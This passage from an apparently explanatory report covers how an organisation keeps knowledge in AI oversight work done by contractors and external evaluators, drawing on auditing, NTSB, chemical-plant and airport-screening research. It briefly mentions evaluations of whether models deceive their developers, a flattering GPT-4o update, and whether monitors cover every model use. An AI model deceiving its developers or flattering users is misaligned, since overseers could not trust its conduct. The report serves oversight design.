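The two sides disagree about why the three were fired. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to Korbak, OpenAI told him in person but not in writing that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email, which she said it had allowed her to do for recruiting. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information, and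 it did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the details that would settle the dispute.

Whichever account is right, METR lost the person who knew what it had asked for and why. If employees believe Korbak's account, the next contact may also be more careful about what they tell outsiders, who probably won't notice what is left out. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI announced plans for two more METR assessments.

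A host can reduce this risk by giving outsiders two contacts from different teams and keeping a shared log of questions and answers. The log also protects the contacts, who can point to it if anyone later asks what they disclosed.

### What evaluators say about their field

As AI companies expanded safety evaluations, Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported widespread questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Part of the problem is the limited time companies give evaluators. In *Scheming research*, Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, describes having three days with a near-final OpenAI model. Apollo said the results were not substantial evidence either way.

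Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that longer access to a finished model would not be enough, because someone who sees only the model can't assess many of the risks. These risks depend on a company's procedures and norms, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm.

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four partners. Their staff work on the premises but are not embedded contractors in the nuclear sense, because OpenAI doesn't supervise them as it does its employees.

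The new arrangements allow much more time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit and plans for a fuller assessment in early 2027. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

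Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

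Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The rule is understandable because an employee's remark may be wrong, but it most restricts the publication of knowledge that nobody has written down. For example, an engineer's comment that a certain alert is "always noise" would be valuable to an evaluator but difficult to prove. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

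Other terms limit independence more directly. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the published results. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is reasonable if attackers could exploit a finding, but less so if the finding is merely embarrassing.

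Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. An evaluator can therefore be independent of the company and still not seem neutral to everyone.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that from January 2028 Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI currently gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts do. Accountants have debated for decades how long an outside auditor should stay with a client.

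### How long an auditor should stay

A publicly traded company must have an outside firm audit its accounts every year. The same firm may do this for decades. It gets to know the business, but it may also grow comfortable with the managers or reluctant to lose the fee. If familiarity does more harm than good, long engagements should produce worse accounts.

Van Johnson, Inder Khurana and Kenneth Reynolds tested this in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (2002) by comparing clients of the six largest audit firms, matched by industry and size. They measured unexpected accruals and how well accruals predicted later profits. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived or left as cash, so they depend on managers' estimates, and unusually large ones can indicate error or manipulation. Companies that had used the same auditor for two or three years had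 lower-quality accounts than those that had used theirs for four to eight. The researchers found no decline in quality at nine years or more.

In *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2004), Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy compared companies cited for fraudulent accounts between 1990 and 2001 with similar companies that had not been cited, and then with all the other companies for which they had data. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's engagement, and they found no evidence that it became more likely in long engagements.

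Neither study proves that inexperience was the cause. A company planning a fraud may change its auditor first, and auditors may drop clients they distrust, so the remaining long engagements would tend to be with honest companies. Compulsory rotation helps with this problem because neither side chooses the date of the change.

Italy has required listed companies to change their audit firm every nine years since the 1970s. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and colleagues found that incoming firms worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year but charged about 16% less. The quality of reported profits was lower in the first three years after a change than later. Another Italian study, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2016) by Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta, found that auditors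 were most cautious in their last three years with a client. By then they knew the client well and could not be reappointed, so they had less reason to please it.

Changing the person within the same firm may have different effects. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied China, where the partner in charge of an audit must hand over after a fixed period. They found that auditors corrected accounts before publication more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner knew that a colleague would soon see the work, while the new one had a fresh view and could still use the firm's files.

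These results favour a long engagement with a fixed end, with the people changing more often than the firm. They apply only roughly to AI. Even in the early years of an engagement, when audits are weaker, an auditor spends weeks or months with the client, which is longer than most AI evaluators get. A company's accounts also keep much the same structure from year to year, while a new model can make some of what an evaluator learned obsolete. The insurer's outside firm has the drawbacks of both arrangements, because it returns before each major update but sends new people. The insurer should ask for at least one returning tester each time, and for the notes from earlier visits.

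### Borrowing the manufacturer's knowledge

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the people who know most about it usually work for the companies that may be to blame. The NTSB, which investigated the ValuJet and Air Midwest crashes, has only about 400 employees to cover all kinds of transport, so it invites organisations such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union to join the investigation as "parties".

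Each party supplies technical staff, who join groups covering subjects such as the engines or the maintenance records. An NTSB investigator leads each group. Lawyers and insurers can't take part. After the groups establish the facts, the parties may submit their own view of the cause, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board members vote on the conclusion. A party that breaks the rules can lose its place. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from an investigation of a fatal crash for releasing information early, though Tesla said it had withdrawn.

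The investigation of USAir Flight 427 shows the value of drawing on the manufacturer's knowledge while leaving the conclusion to an independent agency. The Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing all 132 people on board. Two years later, Boeing engineers studying data from one of the investigation's tests noticed that a jammed valve could make the rudder move the opposite way from the pilot's command, which outsiders might never have spotted. Boeing still maintained that the evidence did not show this had happened on Flight 427, and suggested that a pilot had pressed the pedal. In 1999 the NTSB concluded that the rudder had most likely reversed, but its report might have been very different if Boeing had controlled the conclusion.

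RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a review of the NTSB's methods, warned of an inherent conflict of interest in the system, because parties often face lawsuits over the same crash. It recommended that the NTSB make more use of independent experts.

METR's position at OpenAI was weaker than the NTSB's. The NTSB decides what to investigate, can compel companies to produce evidence and doesn't need their approval to publish. It also has permanent investigators who remember earlier crashes. METR had to negotiate its scope and redactions with the company it was investigating. An ordinary host can't give an outsider the NTSB's legal powers, but it can agree that its own staff will explain the facts and the outsider will write the conclusions.

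### When to hire an outsider, and whom to pair them with

A host has good reason to hire an outsider if its own people would otherwise be judging their own decisions, or if it needs a skill too rarely to keep an employee in practice. Neither reason applies to daily work that depends on long experience with the system, such as triage, so an outsider hired for that work offers no such benefit and will soon leave. Even when hiring an outsider makes sense, the host needs an employee who can understand the outsider's findings and act on them.

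The best insider to pair with an outsider is someone who knows how the system behaves but did not make the decision under review. The pairs below are untested suggestions for the insurer, based on the evidence above.

| Work | Reason for an outsider | Main insider | Who should not control the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the chatbot before a major update | Rare skill | Marta | The engineers who run the filters |
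| Investigating a serious incident | Independence | An incident investigator, with an engineer to explain the logs | Anyone whose decision may have contributed |
| Reviewing release decisions | Independence | Marta, who takes no part in them | The head of oversight |

People who made the decisions should still answer the reviewer's questions. The head of oversight can best explain why a release went ahead, but the reviewer should report to the board. The insurer should also name a second contact for each job, because the main contact may leave or fall out with management.

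The timing of the insider's help matters too. If Marta briefs the attackers on the first morning, they will probably test what she already suspects. They could instead spend the first week attacking the chatbot as any customer might, while Marta writes a private list of the weaknesses she knows. They could then compare their findings with her list, and she could explain anything they have misread.

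The comparison also gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses everyone has missed. Suppose Marta lists ten weaknesses and the attackers find six, four of which are on her list. The attackers found 40% of Marta's weaknesses. If their six are also 40% of all the weaknesses, there are about 15 in total. Marta and the attackers have found 12 between them, so about three remain. The true number is probably higher, because some weaknesses are easy for anyone to find and others are hard for everyone. The estimate is also meaningless if Marta shows the attackers her list before they finish searching.

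## Setting contract terms, training and handovers

Marta and the attackers can compare findings only if the insurer lets her share what she knows. Many hosts give contractors as little information and training as they can, partly to protect secrets and save money. Another reason in the United States is that a company that trains and directs another firm's staff may legally count as their employer.

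### Who trained contractors at American chemical plants

On October 23, 1989, an explosion and fire at a Phillips 66 chemical complex in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people, four of them contract workers. A contractor had been working near where the chemicals escaped. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, then asked the John Gray Institute at Lamar University to study contract work in the petrochemical industry, according to OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1991).

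The institute surveyed plant managers, contracting firms, about 600 employees and about 600 contract workers, and studied nine plants closely. Oil & Gas Journal's *Improved Contractor Safety Training Urged* (1991) reports that contract workers worked 32% of the hours in normal running and 54% during planned shutdowns. Among contract workers, 18% had been with their current employer for less than a year, compared with 4% of the plants' own employees. Of the contracting firms, 76% said that they, not the plant, were mainly responsible for safety training on site.

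The economist James Rebitzer analysed the workers' answers in *Job Safety and Contract Workers in the Petrochemical Industry* (1995). Employees had received more than 20 hours of safety training from the plant, while contract workers had received about nine hours from their contractor and three from the plant.

Contract workers also had more accidents. In the survey, 26% of them had needed first aid or a doctor, or had lost a day's work, compared with 19% of employees. But they did much more of the maintenance, which is dangerous work. When Rebitzer compared only maintenance workers, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison may understate the contractors' risk, because many had been in the job for less than the year the question covered.

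Supervision seemed to matter more than the type of contract. Rebitzer counted contract workers as closely supervised if they had to report accidents and safety problems to the plant's managers, and only 28% had to. Among maintenance workers, close supervision was associated with an accident rate about 20% lower. The true effect could be smaller, because plants that supervised contractors closely may also have given them safer jobs, and only about a quarter of the plants approached supplied names of contract workers to interview.

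Plant managers had a reason to avoid supervising contract workers, even though such supervision seemed to help. In its summary of Rebitzer's work, the Upjohn Institute, a labour research centre, explains that lawyers for injured contract workers often tried to prove that the plant was the real employer, since it usually had more money than the contractor. To avoid that liability, managers left the training to contractors, who did it less well.

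One of the nine plants did the opposite. Oil & Gas Journal's *Contradictions Seen in OSHA's Safety Study* (1990) describes managers there who had almost eliminated differences in safety practice between contract workers and direct employees, paid both groups similar wages, and wanted the contract workers to stay. Nearly 90% of the contract workers had been there since the plant was built, and both groups reported the lowest injury rates of the nine plants. We can't tell from a single plant which of these policies worked.

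Industry and labour both criticised the institute's report. *Petrochem Health, Safety Training at Issue* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) records the Chemical Manufacturers Association's objection that the report had found no link between contractors and major accidents. A union president complained that the report should have called contract work inherently less safe. The association's point is fair, because the surveys counted injuries, not major accidents.

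The industry's own figures couldn't settle the matter either, because employers recorded injuries by company and not by site. An injury to a contract worker at a chemical plant might be counted as a construction injury (Frazier, 1991, in *Managing Workplace Safety and Health in the Petrochemical Industry*). A quarter of the plant managers surveyed didn't know how many contract workers had died at their plants, though almost all knew the number for their own staff. The insurer would have the same gap in its records if its vendor kept a separate log of its readers' mistakes.

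For AI oversight, the greater worry is harm to the people the work protects. A 2017 study of hospital cleaners by Litwin, Avgar and Becker found that infections rose after hospitals outsourced the cleaning. The cleaners felt cut off from the organisation and its staff. Someone who works alone rating chatbot replies, for a company that never speaks to them, is in a similar position.

### Technology companies and the fear of being the employer

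Technology companies have faced the same legal pressure. In 1999 an appeals court ruled that thousands of people who had worked for Microsoft through staffing agencies since 1986 were entitled to stock options, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Temp Workers Stand to Gain in Microsoft Ruling*. They qualified if they were common-law employees, which depends on the facts of the working relationship, not on whose payroll they were on. Microsoft later agreed to pay $97 million to settle the claims of these "permatemps", some of whom had worked there for 14 years (Andersen, *Microsoft settles permatemps lawsuits for $97 million*).

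Microsoft responded by making such long stays impossible. From 2000, temporary workers had to take a 100-day break after a year (Directions on Microsoft, *Temps Face 100-Day Break*, 2000). In 2014 Microsoft changed the limit to 18 months, followed by at least six months without access to its buildings or network, and extended it to vendors' staff, who could previously stay indefinitely. In the memo, published by GeekWire (2014), Microsoft said the reason was to protect confidential information, so legal risk may not have been the only motive.

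With an 18-month limit, two-thirds of posts change hands each year even if nobody leaves early. This 67% turnover is the same as among the insurer's contract staff. People can return after the break, but the model they knew may no longer be in use.

According to GeekWire's *How Microsoft is reshaping the way it uses external workers*, Microsoft exempted suppliers that managed their own staff and delivered an agreed result, and it wanted most external staff to work that way. The exemption solves the turnover problem but removes the host's supervision, which was associated with fewer accidents in the chemical plants.

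Google's rules have changed in similar ways. ITPro's *Google worried about insider threats from temporary workers and contractors* describes an internal guide that told employees not to invite contract staff to important meetings or let them join professional development training. The guide mentioned the risk that Google could be found a joint employer, which would mean sharing an employer's legal duties with the firm that pays the workers. At Google's data centres, workers' contracts with one supplier ended after two years without exception, and they had to wait six months to reapply (Data Center Dynamics' *Underpaid and overworked*).

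Requiring suppliers to treat their staff well could also help make a host a joint employer of those staff. In January 2024 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces US law on union bargaining, ruled that Google was a joint employer of staff supplied by Cognizant. It relied partly on a 2019 Google policy that required suppliers to pay at least $15 an hour and provide health insurance. Google appealed, and that April it dropped the policy and restricted contract staff's access to its internal systems, as Free Malaysia Today's *Google scraps minimum wage, benefits rules for suppliers, staffing firms* (2024) reported.

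Companies revise these rules often, so a manager should ask the purchasing department for the current version. In its current statement, *Our approach to working with suppliers and staffing partners around the world*, Google promises contract staff what they need for their work, "no more, no less". They can report concerns, including anonymously, through the same helpline as employees.

### What counts as control today

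The US test for joint employment in union bargaining is now fairly narrow. In February 2026 the NLRB formally reinstated its 2020 rule, under which a joint employer must exercise "substantial direct and immediate" control over another firm's workers (Bloomberg Government, *NLRB Formalizes Return of First Trump Joint Employer Rule*, 2026). A union was challenging the rule in a federal appeals court in March (James and Blakely, *NLRB Withdraws 2023 Joint Employer Rule, Reinstates 2020 Standard in "Ministerial" Action*, 2026). Under the rule's text, as reproduced by J. J. Keller, a company controls supervision directly if it instructs another employer's staff how to do their work.

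Wage law has its own test for joint employment. The Labor Department proposed a new one in April 2026, based on four factors that include whether a company hires or fires the worker and how much it supervises them (DLA Piper's *US Department of Labor proposes rule clarifying joint employer status* (2026)). Joint employers share liability for unpaid overtime, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Department of Labor proposes new joint-employer standard* (2026). Public comments on the proposal closed on June 22.

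Safety law gives hosts much less reason to distance themselves from contract workers. OSHA typically treats a staffing agency and its client as joint employers of temporary workers, both responsible for obeying the law. Korea went further in 2017 and made companies legally accountable for the safety of contract workers. *Outsourcing Workplace Safety* (Ha, 2021) reports that the number of contract workers then fell by 18.1% in affected workplaces relative to others. This suggests some companies had used contractors partly to avoid liability.

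A host in the United States can probably tell contractors how its system fails without much legal risk, because that is information. Correcting individual ratings by a vendor's readers looks more like instruction. After asking a lawyer how the law separates the two, the insurer could train the vendor's team leader thoroughly and leave daily corrections to the leader.

### What AI data workers report

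Workers' accounts suggest that hosts and vendors still withhold a lot from them. Most of the US data workers in the union survey regularly lacked adequate training. The Communications Workers of America also reported that only 23% had health insurance through their employer, and called for workers to be able to organise without fear of breaking restrictive confidentiality agreements. A reviewer who has signed such an agreement may not know whether it allows them to tell the host about a problem in the vendor's work.

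*Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinationals, describes the work as essential but largely precarious and invisible. Like the union, SOMO campaigns on these issues. Neither account includes the number of hours of training the host provided, which the petrochemical study recorded more than thirty years ago.

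### Seven contract terms and what they cost

A contract can deal with most of these problems, but each term adds expense, takes time or limits freedom. The costs here assume that the insurer pays its vendor $30 for each hour a reader works, an invented rate that is twice the median wage in the union survey.

**Length and renewal.** The insurer's vendor contract ends in September, when all fourteen readers would leave together. A two-year contract would avoid that if the renewal decision came six months before the end and half the posts ended on a different date. The insurer would lose some freedom to change vendors, so it should keep the right to leave early if the work fails its checks. It should also find out whether its purchasing rules set a time limit that would prevent such a contract.

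**Access to incident records.** OSHA's 1990 proposal would have required chemical plants to tell contractors about known hazards related to their work, and the insurer can accept the same duty by contract. If forty records still apply and an employee takes half an hour to remove the customers' names from each, preparing them will take 20 hours. Sharing them also creates a risk of leaks. The insurer should also invite the team leader to its incident meetings. Over 80% of the petrochemical plants had a joint safety committee, but Frazier noted that contract workers rarely took part.

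**Training paid for by the host.** The chemical plants' employees received at least eight more hours of safety training than the contract workers. Giving fourteen readers eight extra hours each would cost the insurer $3,360, plus $2,160 a year for the nine who replace leavers. Marta would lose a day each time a group started. Paying for the hours matters because low-paid readers have little reason to study in their own time.

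**Protected reporting.** Ines's direct line to the developer's incident team would suit the insurer as well, and the confidentiality clause should expressly allow it. The main drawback is false alarms. If every reader sends one a month and each takes half an hour to check, the insurer spends seven hours a month on them.

**Overlap between outgoing and incoming staff.** A vendor that has just lost a contract has no reason to train its rival's staff. The insurer therefore has to agree the price of a handover when it signs the contract, and hold back part of the final payment until the handover is complete. It should also let the new vendor hire the old vendor's readers, which may be the cheapest way to keep what they know. A rule like Microsoft's, which from 2014 made former employees wait six months before returning as external staff, can get in the way of this.

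**Ownership of notes.** The IAEA advises nuclear operators that have lost knowledge through outsourcing to ask whether missing contract terms contributed. The insurer's contract should give it ownership of the readers' notes, guidelines and discussions of doubtful cases, and require the vendor to send a copy every month in a format the insurer can open. If the insurer asks for these only when the contract ends, the people who could explain a gap may already have left. The vendor may charge more for this, particularly if it uses the same guidelines for other clients, and it can reasonably keep ownership of its general methods.

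**Conversion to employment.** Agencies often charge a fee when a client hires one of their workers. For the engineer whose contract ends in March, a fee of 20% of a $120,000 salary would be $24,000. On the insurer's scale, permanent employment would cut the engineer's leaving score from 5 to 1 and the total from 20 to 4. The post would be just as hard to refill, though, so someone else still has to learn which alerts are false alarms. The insurer would also have to keep paying the salary if it later needed fewer engineers.

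### Costing a four-week overlap for twenty reviewers

Overlap is the contract term managers are most likely to cut, because the host pays two people for one post. If a host is replacing a vendor team of twenty full-time reviewers at $30 an hour, keeping all twenty for four extra weeks costs 20 × 160 × $30, or $96,000, just under 8% of the team's yearly bill.

Starting without an overlap also costs money. If newcomers work at half speed for their first four weeks, they leave 1,600 hours of work undone, worth $48,000 at the same rate. If a newcomer and an experienced reviewer working as a pair get through one person's normal load, a full overlap leaves no backlog. A cheaper version keeps only the five best reviewers, each of whom teaches four newcomers and does no reviewing.

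| Handover | Extra pay | Work left undone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Five experienced reviewers stay four weeks | $24,000 | $48,000 | $72,000 |
| All twenty stay four weeks | $96,000 | $0 | $96,000 |

The full overlap therefore costs $48,000 more than no overlap, and the smaller overlap costs $24,000 more. If a serious incident would cost the host $600,000, the full overlap pays for itself by cutting the chance of an incident by 8 percentage points, and the smaller overlap by cutting it by 4. Nobody has measured how much a handover cuts that chance. The smaller overlap seems the better choice for routine rating, since a few reviewers probably hold most of the unwritten knowledge.

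Spending the same $24,000 to keep all twenty for a single week would probably be worse. If the team meets three very unusual cases a week, the newcomers would see about three with an experienced person beside them instead of about twelve.

### Can an AI tool that searches the records replace the overlap?

A host might save this money by writing everything down and giving newcomers an AI tool that answers questions from the files. The best evidence for this approach comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies based on earlier conversations, giving particular weight to those of the best agents. Agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and new agents gained far more. With the assistant, agents with two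 months' experience did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

Newcomers had evidently gained skills, through the assistant, from experienced agents they had never sat beside. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which new agents had seldom met but which appeared often enough in the assistant's training data for it to learn from. Marta's life insurance conversation may have happened only once, which would be too rare for the assistant to learn from. The most experienced agents gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

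Relying on a tool may also weaken its users' skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

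A search tool also can't find what nobody recorded. In a 2025 experiment, METR found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use the AI tools of the time, and it listed unwritten knowledge of the projects among the likely reasons. Models have since improved greatly, and in February 2026 METR judged that programmers were probably faster with the newer ones. A better model will make fuller use of the insurer's files, but it won't learn why the third rewording of a question bothered Marta unless she tells someone.

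The insurer should build such a tool anyway, because it would find the reason for the flood filter in seconds. The tool should link every answer to the record behind it, and a named employee should mark records that no longer apply. Otherwise the tool could give a wrong answer based on an old incident report, as the chatbot did with the outdated leaflet. If the tool finds no record of an incident, that is also only weak evidence that none happened. The money saved on lookups is best spent on a shorter overlap devoted to unusual cases.

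### What the EU AI Act requires of the people

The EU's AI Act will soon set a minimum for some of these arrangements. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that those people can understand its limits, notice abnormal behaviour, avoid trusting it too much, override it and stop it.

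The duty does not depend on who employs the person, so a contractor can do the work. But a vendor's reader who sees one conversation at a time and can't stop anything would lack the understanding and authority the duty requires. A host that limits its involvement with such a reader for fear of being treated as the employer would have trouble meeting the Act's standard.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that July in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A chatbot that only answers questions about policies probably isn't on the list, but one that helped set life insurance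 premiums would be. If the insurer plans such a use and signs a two-year vendor contract in the autumn of 2027, the duty will begin within the first few months, so the training and the authority to stop the system need to be in the contract from the start.

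## Testing whether knowledge is being lost

Better contract terms and a longer handover should help the insurer keep what its reviewers know, but it still has to check whether they worked. It can start with a few quick counts from its existing records, then test its reviewers on actual cases.

### Four counts

| Count | What it misses | How someone could make it look better |
|---|---|---|
| Median time on the system | The loss of one very experienced person | Counting years in the field, or leaving vacancies unfilled |
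| Share of staff who were there for the last serious incident | Which posts those people hold, and what they learned | Calling a recent minor incident serious |
| Tasks only one person can do | Tasks nobody can do any more | Naming a deputy who has never done the task |
| Questions sent to people who have left | Questions nobody knows to ask | Discouraging calls, or not logging them |

Median time on a system may fall only slightly when a team loses most of its experience. Suppose five people have been on a system for 6, 8, 10, 12 and 60 months, a median of 10. If a newcomer replaces the longest-serving person, the median falls only to 8, although the team's combined experience drops from 96 months to 36. If the newest person leaves instead and nobody replaces them, the median rises to 11.

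Suppose only four of the insurer's thirty people were there for the flood error: Marta, one of her colleagues, the head of oversight and the agency engineer. That is 13%, and it will fall to 10% when someone replaces the engineer in March. The percentage doesn't show that neither incident investigator was there.

A deputy should count as a trained replacement only after doing the task while the usual person is away. Otherwise the insurer may repeat British Energy's mistake of accepting a promise of training instead of a trained replacement.

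The count of questions to former staff is the hardest to interpret. If nobody calls the engineer in April, the notes may be excellent, the engineer's new client may not allow calls, or nobody may have noticed that an alert needs explaining. The insurer should therefore also log questions that nobody could answer.

A host should calculate these figures itself from each contractor's start and leaving dates. At some American airports, private companies screen passengers under contract to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). According to GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2012), the companies reported their own staff turnover, but the TSA didn't check the figures or require the companies to define turnover the way it did, so it couldn't reliably compare them with its own.

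### How airports test baggage screeners

Bombs are so rare in passengers' bags that a screener could get worse for years without anyone noticing. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace one remedy to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who proposed in 1964 that artificial signals mixed with real ones could help people who watch for rare events.

Many airports do this with threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener flags an item, the machine immediately shows whether it was one of the stored images. If it wasn't, staff search the bag. The machine records each hit and miss, and EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

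The scores do seem to reflect how well screeners detect real threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million fictional images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport had also sent people through with real prohibited items, and the screeners caught 79% of the items. A hit rate one standard deviation higher on the images was associated with an increase in the chance of catching a real item from 79% to about 85%. But screeners found the fictional items more often than the real ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that someone would catch 90% of real threats.

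In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger had 416 working screeners judge 40 images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. The 82 who had completed a computer training programme, averaging 88 sessions of 20 minutes, did far better than the rest. Training accounted for about half the variation in scores, while days on the job had no significant effect. The paper doesn't describe random assignment to the training, so the trained group may have differed in other ways too.

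One plausible explanation is that people almost never encounter a bomb in daily work or learn that they missed one, whereas in training they do both. Marta can find out from complaints and incident reports when she was wrong, but a vendor reader can't.

Training probably has diminishing returns. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of 5,717 screeners whose detection improved quickly over the first 50 hours of computer training and more slowly after that. If learning to read chatbot conversations is similar, the eight extra hours of training costed for the vendor's readers would be only a start.

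In an experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, certified screeners spotted guns and knives better than students did. An automatic aid that flagged suspicious bags improved the students' results but not the screeners'. The insurer should therefore run some of its tests with any AI assistant switched off, or the assistant may hide a loss of skill among new reviewers.

### Why a good score can mislead

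Screeners sometimes recognise that an image is a test without recognising the threat in it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a representative sample of images, and 24% of the images showed signs of being artificial. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over four years, but the data could not show whether the screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images.

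A test can also focus reviewers' attention too narrowly. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for letters that rarely appeared on a screen. Adding test items helped them find the rare letters, but mainly those that resembled the test items. If the insurer plants only flood cases, its reviewers may become very good at flood cases and no better at anything else, while their scores would make them look generally alert.

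People can also cheat on tests. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) confirmed that staff had undermined undercover tests for months in 2003 and 2004. They followed the testers on foot and by surveillance camera, then warned the checkpoints and described who was coming. Managers from both the contractor and the TSA had directed this, so employing the managers directly would not have prevented it. One of the contractor's screeners raised the allegation in a letter.

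Milder problems are probably more common. GAO's 2016 report *Aviation Security* found that almost 14% of airports had submitted no results from fictional images in 2013. When the TSA hired outside testers to repeat its undercover tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran the tests. Local managers had struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise.

The insurer should therefore have someone outside the oversight function run its tests. An auditor should ask who knew about the tests in advance and what changed after the last poor result. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in 2026 that undercover tests had found serious weaknesses in the TSA's screening, and that the agency had still not responded five months later.

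### Planting cases in AI oversight

The insurer can make seeded tests from its own incidents. For the flood error, it could write a conversation in which the chatbot tells a customer that theft cover includes a bicycle left in the street, again because of an outdated leaflet. For the life insurance conversation, the customer could be a man asking repeatedly about his business partner's policy. Changing the details stops long-serving staff from recognising the incident, but the cause or warning sign has to stay the same.

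Marta is the best person to write these cases, but then she can't take the test. A second expert should independently judge which cases deserve escalation, because a case on which experts disagree is a poor test of a newcomer. The chatbot's replies in the cases must also match the current model's style. To check this, the insurer could mix 20 planted conversations with 20 real ones and ask an outsider to pick out the planted ones. If the outsider does much better than guessing, the cases need more work.

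The planted cases then go into the ordinary queue. Reviewers should know that tests happen but not when, and the software should identify a test as soon as someone escalates it, so that the duty manager doesn't try to phone a fictional customer. The insurer should record how far each case is escalated, because retraining the readers won't help if they flag a case and the vendor's team leader drops it.

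Harmless cases that look suspicious matter just as much, because a reviewer who escalates everything would catch every planted problem. Suppose the insurer plants 40 problems and 40 harmless cases. One reviewer escalates 36 of the problems and 4 of the harmless cases, and another escalates 38 and 20. The second reviewer catches more problems but is worse at telling the two kinds apart. Psychologists measure this ability with d′, which is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on the bell curve. The first reviewer's d′ is about 2.6 (1.28 − (−1.28)), and the second's is about 1.6 (1.64 − 0).

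Planting cases suits work that people do many times a day, but release decisions are too rare for it. The insurer could instead give the deputy head of oversight a written exercise based on a disguised version of OpenAI's decision on the flattering GPT-4o update, and ask what the deputy would want to know before deciding.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the insurer's long-serving employees catch 36 of 40 planted cases, or 90%, and new contractors catch 28, or 70%. The two groups together caught 64 of 80, or 80%. If they were really equally good, chance would still produce some gap, and its typical size is the standard error:

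√(0.8 × 0.2 × (1/40 + 1/40)) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percentage points

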